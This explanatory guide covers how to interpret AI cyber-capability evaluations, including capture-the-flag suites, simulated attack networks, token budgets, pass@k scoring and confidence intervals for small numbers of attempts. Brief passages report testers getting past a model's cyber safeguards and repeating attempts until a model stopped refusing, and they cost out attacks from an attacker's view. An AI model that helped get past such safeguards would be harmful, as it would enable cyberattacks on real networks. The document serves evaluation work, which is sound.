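# How to read small AI cyber test suites and claims of sudden capability jumps

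## Cyber test suites, time horizons and the meaning of a capability jump

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The tester gives the model the tools a human hacker would use and a target, usually a simulated machine or network, then records how far the model gets on its own. Governments follow the results to judge how soon attackers might have capable help from AI, and AI companies run similar tests before they release a model. Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked how well AI models can hack since 2023.

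The tests use few targets. In May 2026 AISI had two simulated networks, and its headline results came from ten attempts per model on each. It also had a larger set of short exercises, 96 of them by July. Based on tests like these, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, described a new model from the US company Anthropic as "a step up over previous frontier models" (frontier models are the most capable of their time). A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used the phrase "step-change". Such phrases can imply several different claims, and readers need to know how the tests work before they can separate them.

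### Capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, which testers borrowed from security competitions. Ghanem (2025) explained the set-up in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own tests. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server. The player connects to the server and scores by exploiting the weakness and returning the flag. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. But Ghanem noted that the result is pass or fail, so a model that fell just short gets the same zero as one that never found a way in.

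AISI's collection of these single-skill exercises, its narrow cyber suite, covers vulnerability research, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on web applications, and cryptography. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) breaks down 70 of the 96 tasks as follows.

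| Level | Human experience the tasks call for | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the apprentice level at less than one year of experience, so "apprentice-level" may not mean the same difficulty in two AISI publications. The expert level has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert average.

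CTFs leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard. According to Ghanem, a typical CTF tests skills only on Linux and consists of a handful of containers (lightweight isolated environments) that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. It has few false leads and seldom any monitoring that would catch a careless intruder. It also omits much of the reconnaissance that real attackers do, because competition players would find it boring, although Ghanem expected that work to be very informative about models. A high CTF score therefore shows that a model has the separate skills, but not whether it can combine them.

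### Cyber ranges: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many linked steps. The attacker may need to find a password on one machine, use it to enter another, and return to the first with information found along the way.

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps spread over 4 subnets (separated sections of the network) and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and describes the attack as running from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, gives the more specific goal of stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The paper says that the steps include stealing credentials, moving between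 machines and reverse engineering, and that the designers grouped the 32 steps into nine milestones.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* described Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment. The range also has ordinary office-type IT sections, and Mythos Preview got stuck in those when it first failed at Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that the failure therefore did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

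Step counts let a reader compare two models on the same range, but they don't show which of two ranges is harder. The designers choose how to divide a range into steps, and one step may take an hour's work or a day's. A model completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, while Cooling Tower, which has seven, was still unsolved.

Both ranges are easy targets compared with a well-run company's network. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, there are no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a "small, weakly defended company network".

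### Why the suites are small and why testers keep them fixed

Ranges are scarce because they are hard to build. A realistic range needs firewalls between its sections and machines that run different operating systems, which the container software behind most CTFs handles badly. Ghanem said AISI dealt with this by running many virtual machines inside large dedicated servers. Writing the content is even harder, because the clues on different machines have to fit together into a coherent story. For example, a document on one machine might reveal the layout of another part of the network. Tools that assemble ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses tend to lose that coherence. Ghanem added that the people who could write the content by hand are mostly busy defending real networks of the same kind.

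Buying a range off the shelf did not solve the problem either. Ghanem found that existing products were mostly designed to train humans, often with an artificially narrow set of possible actions, or to test quite different, earlier AI systems. Zero Energy, the harder range in AISI's December 2026 results, took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, even with outside help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) names the US security company SpecterOps as a partner in building it and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, as a reviewer of its security architecture.

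Running a range, by contrast, is cheap. AISI put the cost of one full-length run at roughly $85 with either of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A tester who wants more data can buy more attempts at the same range almost immediately, while building a second range takes months. As one would expect, published results cover many attempts at very few scenarios.

Some testers keep their tasks private, so outsiders have to rely on the testers' own descriptions of what a range demands. One reason for the secrecy is contamination. CTF players publish their solutions, and a model may have read them in training, in which case a high score measures memory. *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from the model evaluation company Irregular, lists contamination risk and high design complexity as the two limitations of full attack simulations. Irregular builds its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private.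 AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

Testers try not to change a suite once they have built it. If the tasks changed between two models, a higher score could come from a better model or an easier test. AISI used only 70 of its 96 narrow tasks in July 2026 so that it could compare the results with older ones. For the same reason, it limits how much text a model may process on each narrow task and uses simple supporting software, even though both choices make its scores understate what recent models can do.

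A fixed suite also becomes less useful as models improve, because their scores approach the maximum and the suite can no longer distinguish between them. This is called saturation. AISI reported in May 2026 that without its limit on text, success rates on the narrow suite were so high that it could no longer calculate the measure it uses for long-run trends.

### The vocabulary of a test result

A scenario is one task or range, and an attempt, or run, is one try at it from the start. AISI's April 2026 result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones covers ten attempts at one scenario. A step is one link in the chain of a range, such as stealing the credential that opens the next machine. A completion is an attempt that reaches the final objective. An attempt that stalls at step 31 of The Last Ones is therefore not a completion, although it raises the model's average number of steps completed.

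The token budget is the most text a model may process in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, 40 times the 2.5 million per task it allowed when measuring trends on the narrow suite.

A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that lets it run commands, keep notes and continue over many turns. On The Last Ones, the testers used a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and gave the model the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Scaffolds affect scores a good deal. In one experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by rewriting the instructions and extending the tools, without changing the model.

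A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. One product name can cover several: the Mythos Preview that AISI reported on in May 2026 was a newer checkpoint than the Mythos Preview of its April post, and a stronger one. (Ghanem uses the same word for a stage within a task that earns partial credit, which is a different thing.)

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Following a method from the research non-profit METR, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The 16 minutes are the experts' working time, not the model's. The estimate holds only for tasks like those in the narrow suite, under the 2.5-million-token limit. When the best models' horizons grow at a steady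 percentage rate, analysts express the pace as a doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, a 16-minute horizon would reach 32 minutes after four months and 64 after eight.

### Three claims that "step change" can make

Someone who calls a result a step change may mean that a model completed something no model had completed before, that it scored above the trend of its predecessors, or that the trend itself has become faster, so later models will keep improving at a higher rate. One successful attempt is enough to show a first completion. Showing that a score is above the trend requires comparable results from earlier models and an estimate of what the next one should have scored. Showing that the trend has become faster requires results from several models.

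Suppose a laboratory tests six models, released three months apart, on a 32-step cyber range and gives each model ten attempts.

| Model | Month of release | Average steps reached | Completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| E | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| F | 15 | 17 | 1 |

Model F is the first to complete the range, but its score fits the earlier trend. A straight line through models A to E predicts 17 steps for model F, which is what it scored. Each model after A, including F, gained three steps on its predecessor, so the trend has not sped up. One of F's ten attempts completed the range, while the other nine averaged about 15 steps.

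If F instead averaged 20 steps, it would be three steps above the line, and the claim that it beat the trend would be true. But the scores available at its release would fit a one-off jump and a faster trend equally well, and the next two models, G and H, would not exist yet. If they went on to average 23 and 26 steps, the old gain of three steps per model would have returned, and F would have been a one-off jump. If they averaged 26 and 32, the gain would have doubled and the trend would be faster. In that case H would also have completed every step of the range, so no later model could score higher on it.

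A model can also beat the trend without completing anything. If D had averaged 16 steps with no completions, it would have been well above the trend line but probably wouldn't have made the news.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. In May, it reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded its earlier trends, but said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. "Step-change" in the May post therefore means a result above the trend, and leaves open whether the trend itself has become faster. The trend came from AISI's narrow suite rather than its ranges, because AISI considered two ranges too few for estimating time horizons. A headline such as "AI cracks corporate network as progress accelerates" wrongly uses the range result to support a claim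 about the pace of progress, which only the narrow suite could support.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend" that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cyber exercises. As model F shows, a model can be the first to do this while staying on trend. But the on-trend claim conflicts with AISI's finding that Mythos was above the trend on the narrow suite. The CyBench result can't settle the disagreement, because a model far above the trend could also be the first to complete every task.

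## Establishing what was tested

A model's score on a cyber range depends partly on how the tester ran the model. A reader comparing two scores needs to know seven things about each: the checkpoint, the number of attempts, the token budget, the scaffold, whether the developer's safeguards were on, how much access the model had at the start, and how the tester combined the attempts into a score. If any of these differ, part of the gap between the scores may come from the testing. Some of this information is often missing. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular called on testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, because only some did so.

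### AISI's range results of April and May 2026

AISI published two rounds of range results in the spring of 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both.

| Model | Published | Completions of The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
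| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | Chart only | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Chart only | None |

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined these and other results into an index of cyber ability. Epoch AI had to leave out the newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the checkpoint's average number of steps on that range.

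The four models in the table each had ten attempts at The Last Ones, so their completion counts are reasonably comparable. But AISI also published a chart in April comparing Mythos Preview with older models, most of which had fewer long attempts.

| Models in the April chart | Attempts averaged up to 10 million tokens | Attempts averaged from 10 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
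| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | 0 |

For the models in the middle two rows, the average covers fewer attempts after 10 million tokens. A bend in the line there may only mean that the remaining attempts were better or worse than those no longer included. The shaded band around each line runs from the worst attempt to the best, and ten attempts are more likely than five to include an unusually good one.

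The older models also had fewer attempts at the range. A model with a 10% chance of completing it on each attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, but only a 41% chance in five. AISI's July 2026 comparison removes this problem because every model's average comes from ten runs with a 100-million-token limit.

### Why a larger token budget favours newer models

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that no model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-4o would have completed it.

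AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human takes, although individual tasks vary a lot. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks that only the newer model can do, so the limit hides much of the difference between it and the older one.

Older models also benefit less from extra tokens. According to AISI, they tended to lose track of their progress, recover badly from failures and struggle with long plans, so with a bigger budget they mostly used more tokens before failing. From about November 2025, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. In that study, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

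The advantage lasts only as long as the newer model keeps improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers five models on The Last Ones, with five attempts each. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped making progress well short of the end. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also levelled off within the 100 million tokens, at a high average but still below 32 steps. The other three, including Opus 4.6, were still gaining and might have closed some of the gap with a budget of several hundred million tokens.

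### Comparing models at equal budget or equal cost

A fair comparison at equal budget uses the same scaffold, number of attempts and token limit for both models. Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint each had ten attempts at 100 million tokens, so differences in attempts or budget don't explain the gap between 16 and 22 steps. Ideally the tester reports scores at a range of budgets, as AISI recommends, because a model that trails at 10 million tokens may lead at 100 million.

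Mixing token budgets is sometimes harmless. Epoch AI used GPT-4o's result at 10 million tokens alongside other models' results at 100 million, because GPT-4o had clearly stopped improving long before its limit.

Testers can also divide the same total number of tokens in different ways. A hundred million tokens is enough for one full-length attempt at The Last Ones, three attempts of 33 million, or ten of 10 million. Judging by past results, all ten short attempts would fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares these strategies on other kinds of task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, ten short attempts found a good answer 78% of the time, against 50% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath, where the model uses tools to solve hard mathematics problems, the figures were 65% and 63%. A cyber range, where each step builds on the last, is probably more like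 FrontierMath.

Equal token budgets can mean very unequal spending. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if each has some chance of success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones on average than Sonnet 4.5. The prices are approximate because AISI used the developers' advertised rates but ran the open-weight models through other providers.

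Irregular compares costs by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. Suppose one model costs $85 per run and succeeds three times in ten, while another costs $20 per run and succeeds once in ten. The first costs about $283 per success and the second $200, so an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts may prefer the less reliable model.

The same figure can help a tester choose a budget. With a very low token limit, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. By testing each model at the budget where its cost per success is lowest, a tester can see which one would be cheaper to attack with.

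### Scaffold, safeguards and starting access

A large token budget is of little use without a suitable scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, far less than 100 million tokens, so a long attempt needs some way to shorten the record of earlier work. AISI used a compaction tool for this in the March study. If a tester added such a tool after testing one model and before testing the next, any gain from the tool would look like an improvement in the newer model. Even with the same type of scaffold across models, AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain from larger budgets came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

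The set-up also includes the feedback a model receives. In AISI's cyber tests, the software showed the model whether it had completed the task, but not whether it had made partial progress. Without feedback on completion, a model might stop too early or keep working after it had finished.

Safeguards are measures developers use to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and blocking dangerous answers. A test measures what the model can do if safeguards are off, and what an ordinary user could get it to do if they are on. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 representative of the one it was launching and another that refused less often. A report should make clear which version produced each score.

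Testers also need to say how they counted refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the narrow tasks, AISI repeated the attempts until it stopped refusing. Counting each refusal as a failure would have produced a lower success rate. A low score with safeguards on may also not last. AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, although OpenAI then changed the safeguards.

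A model's starting access determines which parts of an attack the test covers. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold but no credentials, according to The Decoder. Completing the test therefore doesn't show that the model could have broken in from outside. The actual starting access can also differ from what was intended. Help Net Security reported that a router misconfiguration in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services from the start.

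### Pass@k and success per attempt

AISI reports the share of range attempts that succeed. Other testers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the success rate per attempt.

Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and fails all k with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

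pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula gives these values, rounded to the nearest percentage point:

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Pass@5 | Pass@10 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 56% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 81% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 60% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

If one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, a model that fails 95% of attempts still has a better than even chance of passing. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts looks the same as one that succeeds on 60%, because both almost always pass.

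OpenAI uses this kind of score for its 15 internal cyber ranges. It gives the model 16 attempts at each range and records a pass if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 ranges, or 93%, but its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 6% to 93%. It would be 6% if the model succeeded once on each range it passed (14 of 240 attempts), and 93% if it succeeded on every attempt at those ranges.

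In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the ranges and its successor, GPT-5.4, passed 73%. The difference comes from one range, Firewall Evasion, which GPT-5.3-Codex passed and GPT-5.4 failed. Even if the two models were equally able, each with a 5% chance of solving that range per attempt, the first would pass and the second fail about a quarter of the time.

AISI's results look very different under the two scoring methods. If OpenAI's rule were applied to AISI's ten attempts, Opus 4.6 would score 0% across the two ranges, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint would each score 50%, and the newer checkpoint would score 100%. The rule would not show the newer checkpoint's improvement from three completions to six on The Last Ones, because both count as one pass.

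Irregular reported both kinds of score for GPT-5.5 on its CyScenarioBench tests. The model solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate was 26%, compared with 9%. The number of challenges solved rose by a factor of 1.4, while the average success rate almost tripled.

The formula works for one task at a time, so a reader can't use it to convert an average pass@1 across many tasks into an average pass@5. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 52.4%. The formula would predict a pass@5 of about 98%, but the actual figure was 71.4%. The gap arises because the tasks differ in difficulty, and extra attempts add little on tasks the model almost always or almost never solves.

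Comparing one model's average pass rate with another's pass@5 can make them look tied when they are not. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's average pass rate on the expert tasks as 71.4%, which is also GPT-5.4's pass@5. GPT-5.4's average pass rate was 19 percentage points lower.

Pass@k is more useful when an attacker can try many times at little cost and with little risk of discovery. The success rate per attempt matters more when a failed attack could alert the defenders. OpenAI gives this as one reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a set of real weaknesses in web applications.

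### Two checkpoints under one name

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equally good at AISI's ranges. Both had completed The Last Ones, and neither had completed Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed The Last Ones six times and Cooling Tower three times, compared with three and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump in capability.

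Epoch AI found that the public argument about Mythos Preview was confused because different versions shared that name. Some people had said it was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, which was nearly true of the earlier version. Several of the benchmarks they used were also close to saturation, which made the stronger version's lead hard to see.

Epoch AI calls the two versions "early" and "April". The April version is the one Anthropic gave on 7 April to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding weaknesses in important software. Readers can't match AISI's results to these versions by month, because AISI's April post covers the early version and its results for the April version appeared in May.

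GPT-5.5's results also changed. In its system card, the safety report published with the model on 23 April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. About a week later the count was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch, and in May it was 3 of 10. AISI might have run more tests, used another checkpoint or corrected its scoring, and chance alone could produce differences this small. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint had three completions, so GPT-5.5 was well behind, slightly behind or level, depending on which count the reader used.

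The ranking on expert-level narrow tasks also depends on the source. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview a success rate of 73%, higher than both published figures for GPT-5.5, which were 66.7% in the system card and 71.4% in a comparison a week later. But that comparison put Mythos Preview at 68.6%, behind GPT-5.5.

An older model's scores can change after its release. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures came from recent snapshots of earlier models and might differ slightly from those in previous cards. A claimed improvement over GPT-5.5 may therefore be measured against a different snapshot of GPT-5.5 from the one AISI tested in April. To check, a reader needs the checkpoint and test date for both scores.

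## Estimating a success rate from ten attempts

On The Last Ones, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten. Those rates of 30% and 60% describe only these twenty attempts. If AISI had run either checkpoint ten more times, the count could easily have been different, so the results don't establish that the underlying success rate doubled.

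### Why identical attempts end differently

A language model picks each token partly at random, so two attempts that start the same way soon diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although its set-up hadn't changed.

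In one pair of attempts, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search" for a piece of code in one attempt and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first, it looked in a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole folder and succeeded. Both attempts ran at temperature zero, which in theory makes the model always choose the most likely token. But small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can still make attempts diverge, so testers can't remove the randomness by changing this setting.

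The usual way to describe such results is to suppose that the model has a fixed chance p of completing the scenario on each attempt, and that one attempt has no effect on another. The number of completions then follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k completions in n attempts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete the range exactly three times in ten with a probability of 17%, and exactly six times with a probability of 16%. So the two Mythos Preview results could both have come from a model that hadn't changed at all.

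If the attempts are not independent, for example because a network fault spoils several at once, ten attempts contain even less information than the binomial formula implies. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted the same 128 tasks in two separate sessions and succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one and 97 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about that size, so this is a little evidence that repeated tests give consistent results, although it comes from only one pair of sessions.

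### Four ways to calculate an interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Much of the current practice in AI evaluation goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which urged testers to report uncertainty as other sciences do. For a success rate, Miller's method takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

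p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This method, the normal approximation, relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommended it for tests with many questions, and ten attempts are too few. The failure is clearest when a model completes none of them. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures had proved that the model could never succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn against this reading in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed results, has the same problem, because any sample drawn from ten failures contains only failures.

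The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For three completions in ten attempts, its lower limit is about 7%, the success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of completing three or more. Its upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of completing three or fewer. Every rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

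The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. It includes every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The interval therefore doesn't shrink to zero width when the model has no completions.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how likely each success rate was before the test. A flat prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, the updated probabilities after k completions in n attempts follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. Unlike with a confidence interval, the analyst can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, provided the prior was reasonable.

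The four methods give the following 95% intervals for ten attempts.

| Completions | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |

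Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on artificial test results with known true success rates. With 100 results, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With ten results, the binomial formula implies that they contain it only about 77% of the time if all true rates are equally likely, as in the experiment. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary, but these are still a good choice for a reader who wants to be sure of not overstating the evidence.

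The last three columns all lead to much the same conclusion. A model that completes three of ten attempts could have a true success rate of about 10%, or one above 50%.

The flat prior is open to question because agents tend to solve a given task almost always or almost never. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the coding agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks across the two sessions. It solved 10 tasks every time, 83 never, and 35 some of the time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found an even sharper split for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. In five attempts at each, the model fully solved 42 tasks every time, six never, and two in four of the five attempts. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the flat one, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. It lowers the upper limit for 0 of 10 from 28% to about 22%, but hardly changes the interval for 3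 of 10. A model with no completions may therefore be somewhat less likely to have a hidden ability than the table suggests, but ten failures don't rule it out.

### Comparing two models

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good, so comparing them requires a separate test. Fisher's exact test is a common choice for small counts. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints succeeded in three and six of their ten attempts, for a total of nine completions in twenty attempts. If the checkpoints were equally able, chance would split those nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. This probability, called the p-value, is far above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

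Opus 4.6 completed the range in none of its ten attempts, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint in three, and the newer checkpoint in six. The p-value for the difference between Opus 4.6 and the first checkpoint is 0.21, and for the difference between Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint it is 0.011. Ten attempts each are therefore enough to show that the newer checkpoint is better than Opus 4.6 at completing this range, but not enough to show that the first checkpoint is. With ten attempts each, a model needs at least five completions to be significantly better than a model with none, and at least nine to be significantly better than a model with three.

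A high p-value doesn't show that the models are equal. Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference, puts the newer checkpoint's advantage over the first between −12 and +60 percentage points. The data are compatible with both a slight decline and a very large improvement.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. With flat priors, the probability that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint has a higher success rate than the first is about 90%, and the probability that the first is better than Opus 4.6 is about 95%. These figures sound more favourable than Fisher's p-values of 0.37 and 0.21, partly because they are probabilities that one model is better than the other, which p-values are not. Fisher's test is also equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that starts by assuming one model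 is perfect and the other hopeless. On either approach, the newer checkpoint is probably better than the first at completing The Last Ones, but nobody can say by how much.

Completion counts also leave out how far unfinished attempts got. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so comparing step counts might distinguish the two models where completion counts don't. That comparison would require the number of steps each attempt reached. The worst-to-best bands on AISI's range charts can't replace that data, because extra attempts can widen the bands but never narrow them, whereas extra attempts tend to narrow a confidence interval.

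### What a single completion proves

Some readers will object that the exact rate hardly matters, because completing a simulated network attack even once shows that the attack is possible for that model, however wide the confidence interval around its success rate.

This is correct. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. One completion would have been enough to support that conclusion, as long as it didn't depend on a fault in the range or the scoring. A completion like that may be the most important result in the report for someone deciding whether a danger exists at all. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once.

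Three completions prove that Mythos Preview can complete the range, but Opus 4.6 might also be able to, despite failing ten times. A tester would need about 35 straight failures to bring the upper Clopper-Pearson limit on its success rate down to 10%, and about 367 to bring it down to 1%. "The first model to complete The Last Ones" therefore describes the results of AISI's tests and doesn't establish that earlier models lacked the ability.

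The success rate also determines how useful the ability is to an attacker. The earlier figure of $283 per success, for a model that costs $85 per run, assumed a success rate of exactly 30%. With the Clopper-Pearson limits for three completions in ten, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $130 to $1,270. An attacker who could make ten attempts would have a 50% chance of at least one success if the success rate were at the lower limit, and would be almost certain to succeed if it were at the upper limit.

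### How many attempts would be enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the two checkpoints' true success rates were 30% and 60%. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test would show a significant difference only about 12% of the time.

Testers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard formula for the number of attempts per model is

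n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 30% and 60%, the numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.09, so each model needs 42 attempts. Fisher's test is more conservative and would require nearly 50.

AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a full-length run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 gives an idea of the cost.

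| True success rates | Attempts per model | Cost for both models at $85 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | $7,140 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | $15,810 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | $60,520 |

Mythos Preview may cost more per run than the Opus models. Even so, several thousand dollars is a small price for a result that governments rely on. Detecting smaller differences costs much more, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. A tester with a modest budget can reasonably hope to confirm that a success rate has doubled, but not that it has risen from 30% to 40%.

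The number of runs recommended for large benchmarks can mislead here, because one run of a large benchmark contains many attempts, while one run of a cyber range is a single attempt. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, about nine runs per model are enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and one run may be enough for ten points, but each of their runs covers 500 tasks.

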